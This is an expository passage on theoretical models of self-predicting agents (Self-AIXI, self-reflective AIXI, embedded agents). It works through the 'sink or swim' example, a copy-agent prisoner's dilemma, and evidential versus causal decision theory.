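To show how the condition can fail, Wyeth uses an example suggested by a researcher who writes as Diffractor. An agent on an island wants to move to another. It swims very well, but once in the water it could also choose to drown.

Suppose reaching the other island is worth 10 points, staying ashore 6, and drowning 0. The agent knows exactly how the water and the islands work, but it gives equal weight to the hypotheses that it would swim and that it would sink. Both hypotheses make the same predictions about everything it does on land, including a slight chance that it jumps in by mistake.

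The predicted value of jumping is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so the agent stays ashore. If it jumped, it would swim, because once in the water it would compare 10 points for swimming with 0 for sinking. The two hypotheses assign the same probability to each day ashore, so their weights remain equal. Unless the agent ends up in the water by mistake, it never gets the evidence that it would swim.

| Forecast that it would swim | Predicted value of jumping | What it does | What it learns |
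|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | stays | nothing |
| 0.59 | 5.9 | stays | nothing |
| 0.61 | 6.1 | jumps, then swims | that it swims |

The agent correctly expects to stay ashore, and the log-loss bound holds because it covers only what actually happens. The agent's mistake is about what would happen if it jumped.

The agent sees no way to improve on its present action, even though its position is far from the best it could reach. Its shortfall is at most 10 − 6 = 4 while it is ashore and would be 10 − 5 = 5 after a jump. That increase is at least 25%, so the agent fails a condition that allows at most 11%. In Wyeth's words, the condition encodes "in an obfuscated way" the knowledge that the agent would swim, although it has never been in the water.

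Planning a few steps ahead helps only with short crossings. Suppose the crossing takes three strokes after the jump, missing any of them means drowning, and the agent gives itself a probability of 0.8 of making each one. If it plans only the jump, it must rely on its forecast for all three strokes, and jumping is worth 0.8³ × 10 = 5.12. If it also plans the first stroke, jumping is worth 0.8² × 10 = 6.4, so it jumps. If the crossing took four strokes, planning the jump and the first stroke would bring the value back down to 5.12.

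Meulemans and colleagues proved that this kind of failure can occur for any fixed number of planned steps. For each such number, there is a computable environment, and a programming language for defining Solomonoff's prior, for which the agent never comes to act optimally by its own beliefs about the environment. This is true even if the agent's mixture contains the truth about both the environment and itself, so the result disproves the conjecture about Self-AIXI. They also show that the agent's choices do become nearly optimal by those beliefs if the number of planned steps grows without limit.

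AIXI would jump immediately, because its plan includes swimming. It could still stay ashore for another reason, such as believing that the water is full of sharks, and then it wouldn't learn that there are none. Wyeth finds the self-doubting agent's case more jarring, because its designers could have made it trust itself by having it plan the whole crossing. But the robot at the disaster site needs this kind of doubt, even though the swimmer would be better off without it.

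| | Contaminated room | Sink or swim |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that plans all its later actions | keeps going in | jumps and swims |
| Agent that predicts its later actions | learns to stay out | may stay ashore forever |

A small amount of forced experimentation would remove the difficulty for both. Wyeth notes that if every action always has a fixed minimum chance of happening by accident, the agent's predicted values for all its actions converge to the right ones. The swimmer would eventually fall in by accident and learn what happens. However, an agent that tries every action will also take some it can't recover from.

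### Being almost certain of oneself

Wyeth's own proposal, self-reflective AIXI, uses a single mixture to predict the whole sequence of actions and observations. Like Self-AIXI, it chooses each action by looking one step ahead and relying on the mixture to predict what follows. Wyeth gives it a reflective oracle so that the mixture can include an own-procedure hypothesis that covers the agent's choices as well as its forecasts.

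With the oracle, using one mixture or two makes little difference to the agent. Wyeth shows that the joint mixture and the product of Self-AIXI's separate mixtures dominate each other, so their total log losses on any sequence differ by at most a fixed amount. Self-AIXI can approximately learn that it is part of its environment, and self-reflective AIXI can learn that it isn't.

If an agent were certain it would follow its own rule and ran that rule forward from the water, it would predict that it swims. Wyeth tried to prove that near-certainty is enough, in the sense that an agent in a deterministic environment will act almost optimally if it gives enough weight to the true environment combined with its own policy. A later note on the post marks the theorem as broken. The proof assumes that the predicted value of each action reflects the best choice at every later step, but the predicted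 values can be too low for actions the agent wouldn't take.

A version of sink or swim shows how this can happen. Suppose the agent gives weight 0.99 to the hypothesis that it follows its own rule, and 0.01 to the hypothesis that it tosses a coin to pick its actions. If the rule selects staying ashore, the first hypothesis assigns probability 0 to jumping. To evaluate jumping, the agent updates on the supposition that it has jumped, which eliminates the correct hypothesis and leaves only the coin-tosser. A coin-tosser swims half the time, so jumping is worth 5. Staying is worth almost 6, so the rule does select staying ashore, as the agent assumed.

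Every day ashore then confirms that the agent follows its rule. The weight of the correct hypothesis rises from 0.99 to 0.995 after one day and to 0.99999 after ten. But supposing a jump would still eliminate the correct hypothesis, even if its weight had started at 0.999999.

Wyeth doesn't think the theorem is true as stated, but suggests that "cooperative oracles" might repair it. These are reflective oracles chosen from the many that the rules allow because they lead to good outcomes.

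### What one's own choice says about others

Meulemans and colleagues study agents that also predict their actions and observations together. They call each hypothesis a universe because it describes both the agent and its environment. The mixture over universes splits into a self-model, which gives the probability of the agent's next action given the history, and an environment model, which gives the probability of the next observation given the history and that action.

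When an agent uses the same weights to predict its own actions and the world, an action can change what it expects from the world. Suppose two robots come from the same factory, and one isn't sure how the factory programmed them. If it turns left at a junction, it learns something about the program and should raise its probability that the other robot turns left too. Self-AIXI can't make this inference in the same way, because its actions change only the weights of its policies.

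Accounting for such similarities can also speed up learning. Suppose the agent's policy and its environment each have a prior probability of 1/1,000. If the agent treats them as unrelated, the pair has a prior of 1/1,000,000, and the log-loss bound is about 20 bits. If a connection between them raises the pair's prior to 1/2,000, the bound is about 11 bits. Meulemans and colleagues prove that Solomonoff's prior always contains such connections, since a universe with two similar agents is shorter to describe than one with two unrelated agents.

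The main example is the prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Two identical agents play repeatedly, each caring only about the current round. Neither knows that the other is a copy. Each initially assigns probability α to the other being a copy, and otherwise assumes that the other's policy is drawn independently from the same prior over policies.

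Let c be the agent's current probability that the other is a copy. A copy will do whatever the agent does, and an unrelated player cooperates with some probability q in either case. The expected scores are

cooperate: 2c + 2(1 − c)q

defect: c + (1 − c)(1 + 2q)

The difference is 2c − 1, so the agent cooperates if c is above 1/2. The value of q drops out.

In the table, α is 0.2, and the second column gives the probability that a policy drawn from the prior would have defected in every round so far.

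| Rounds of mutual defection | Prior probability of such a run | Probability that the other is a copy | Gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.45 | −0.09 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.11 |

Both agents defect for three rounds. Each time their actions match, they gain evidence that they are copies, and from the fourth round on they cooperate. But if at least a quarter of the prior were on policies that answer defection with defection forever, the probability of a copy would never rise above 1/2, and the agents would always defect. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a large α on grounds of simplicity, because describing two identical agents takes about half as many bits as describing two different ones. The result still depends on the prior, and agents who defect forever never see evidence that they should have cooperated.

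### Evidence, or something still to be decided?

In the fourth round, the agent treats its own cooperation as evidence about the other player. This follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action the agent would be most glad to learn it had taken. Causal decision theory treats the action as an outside intervention that can affect the world but gives no evidence about what the other player is already doing. The other player's probability of cooperating is then the same whatever the agent does, so defecting always earns 1 point more. Two copies who reason this way both defect and get 1 point each instead of 2.

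An agent can combine the two attitudes, deciding some actions and predicting others.

| Agent | Present action | Later actions | What its past actions tell it about |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | decided | decided | nothing |
| Self-AIXI | decided | predicted | its own policy |
| Self-reflective AIXI | decided | predicted | itself and the world |
| Embedded agent with full planning | decided | decided | itself and the world |

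The last row is the ideal form of Meulemans and colleagues' agent. It ignores its self-model when it plans, although the self-model still learns to predict the agent's actions. The researchers describe such an agent as acting as if its actions decided which universe it lives in. Suppose every universe in the mixture is deterministic, so each one already settles what the agent will do. When the agent considers an action, it drops every universe in which it does something else. It then picks the action that leaves the most rewarding universes. The real universe already included that choice, but the agent's forecasts still converge to the correct ones if the mixture contains that universe.

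Treating an action as evidence works well for the copies but badly for the swimmer. If one copy cooperates, that is evidence that the other will too, because they really do reason the same way. The swimmer is 99% sure of its own rule, so jumping would suggest that something has gone wrong with it. An action that an agent is very unlikely to take will often look like a malfunction. Wyeth asks what would happen if an agent read its own source code and became nearly certain of its future decisions. The mixture never gives any finite history probability zero, so the forecasts after an unlikely action are always defined. But they come from hypotheses that the agent has almost ruled out, and Wyeth leaves open how the agent would behave.

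An outside observer can't always tell the two attitudes apart. Meulemans and colleagues describe an agent that learns nothing about the world from its own choices, but gives prior probability α to an environment that copies its action. It cooperates with its twin under the same condition on α as before. The agent wrongly believes that its cooperation causes the other player to cooperate, even though they move at the same time. Its forecasts still converge to the correct ones, because the other player makes the same move as the agent in every round.
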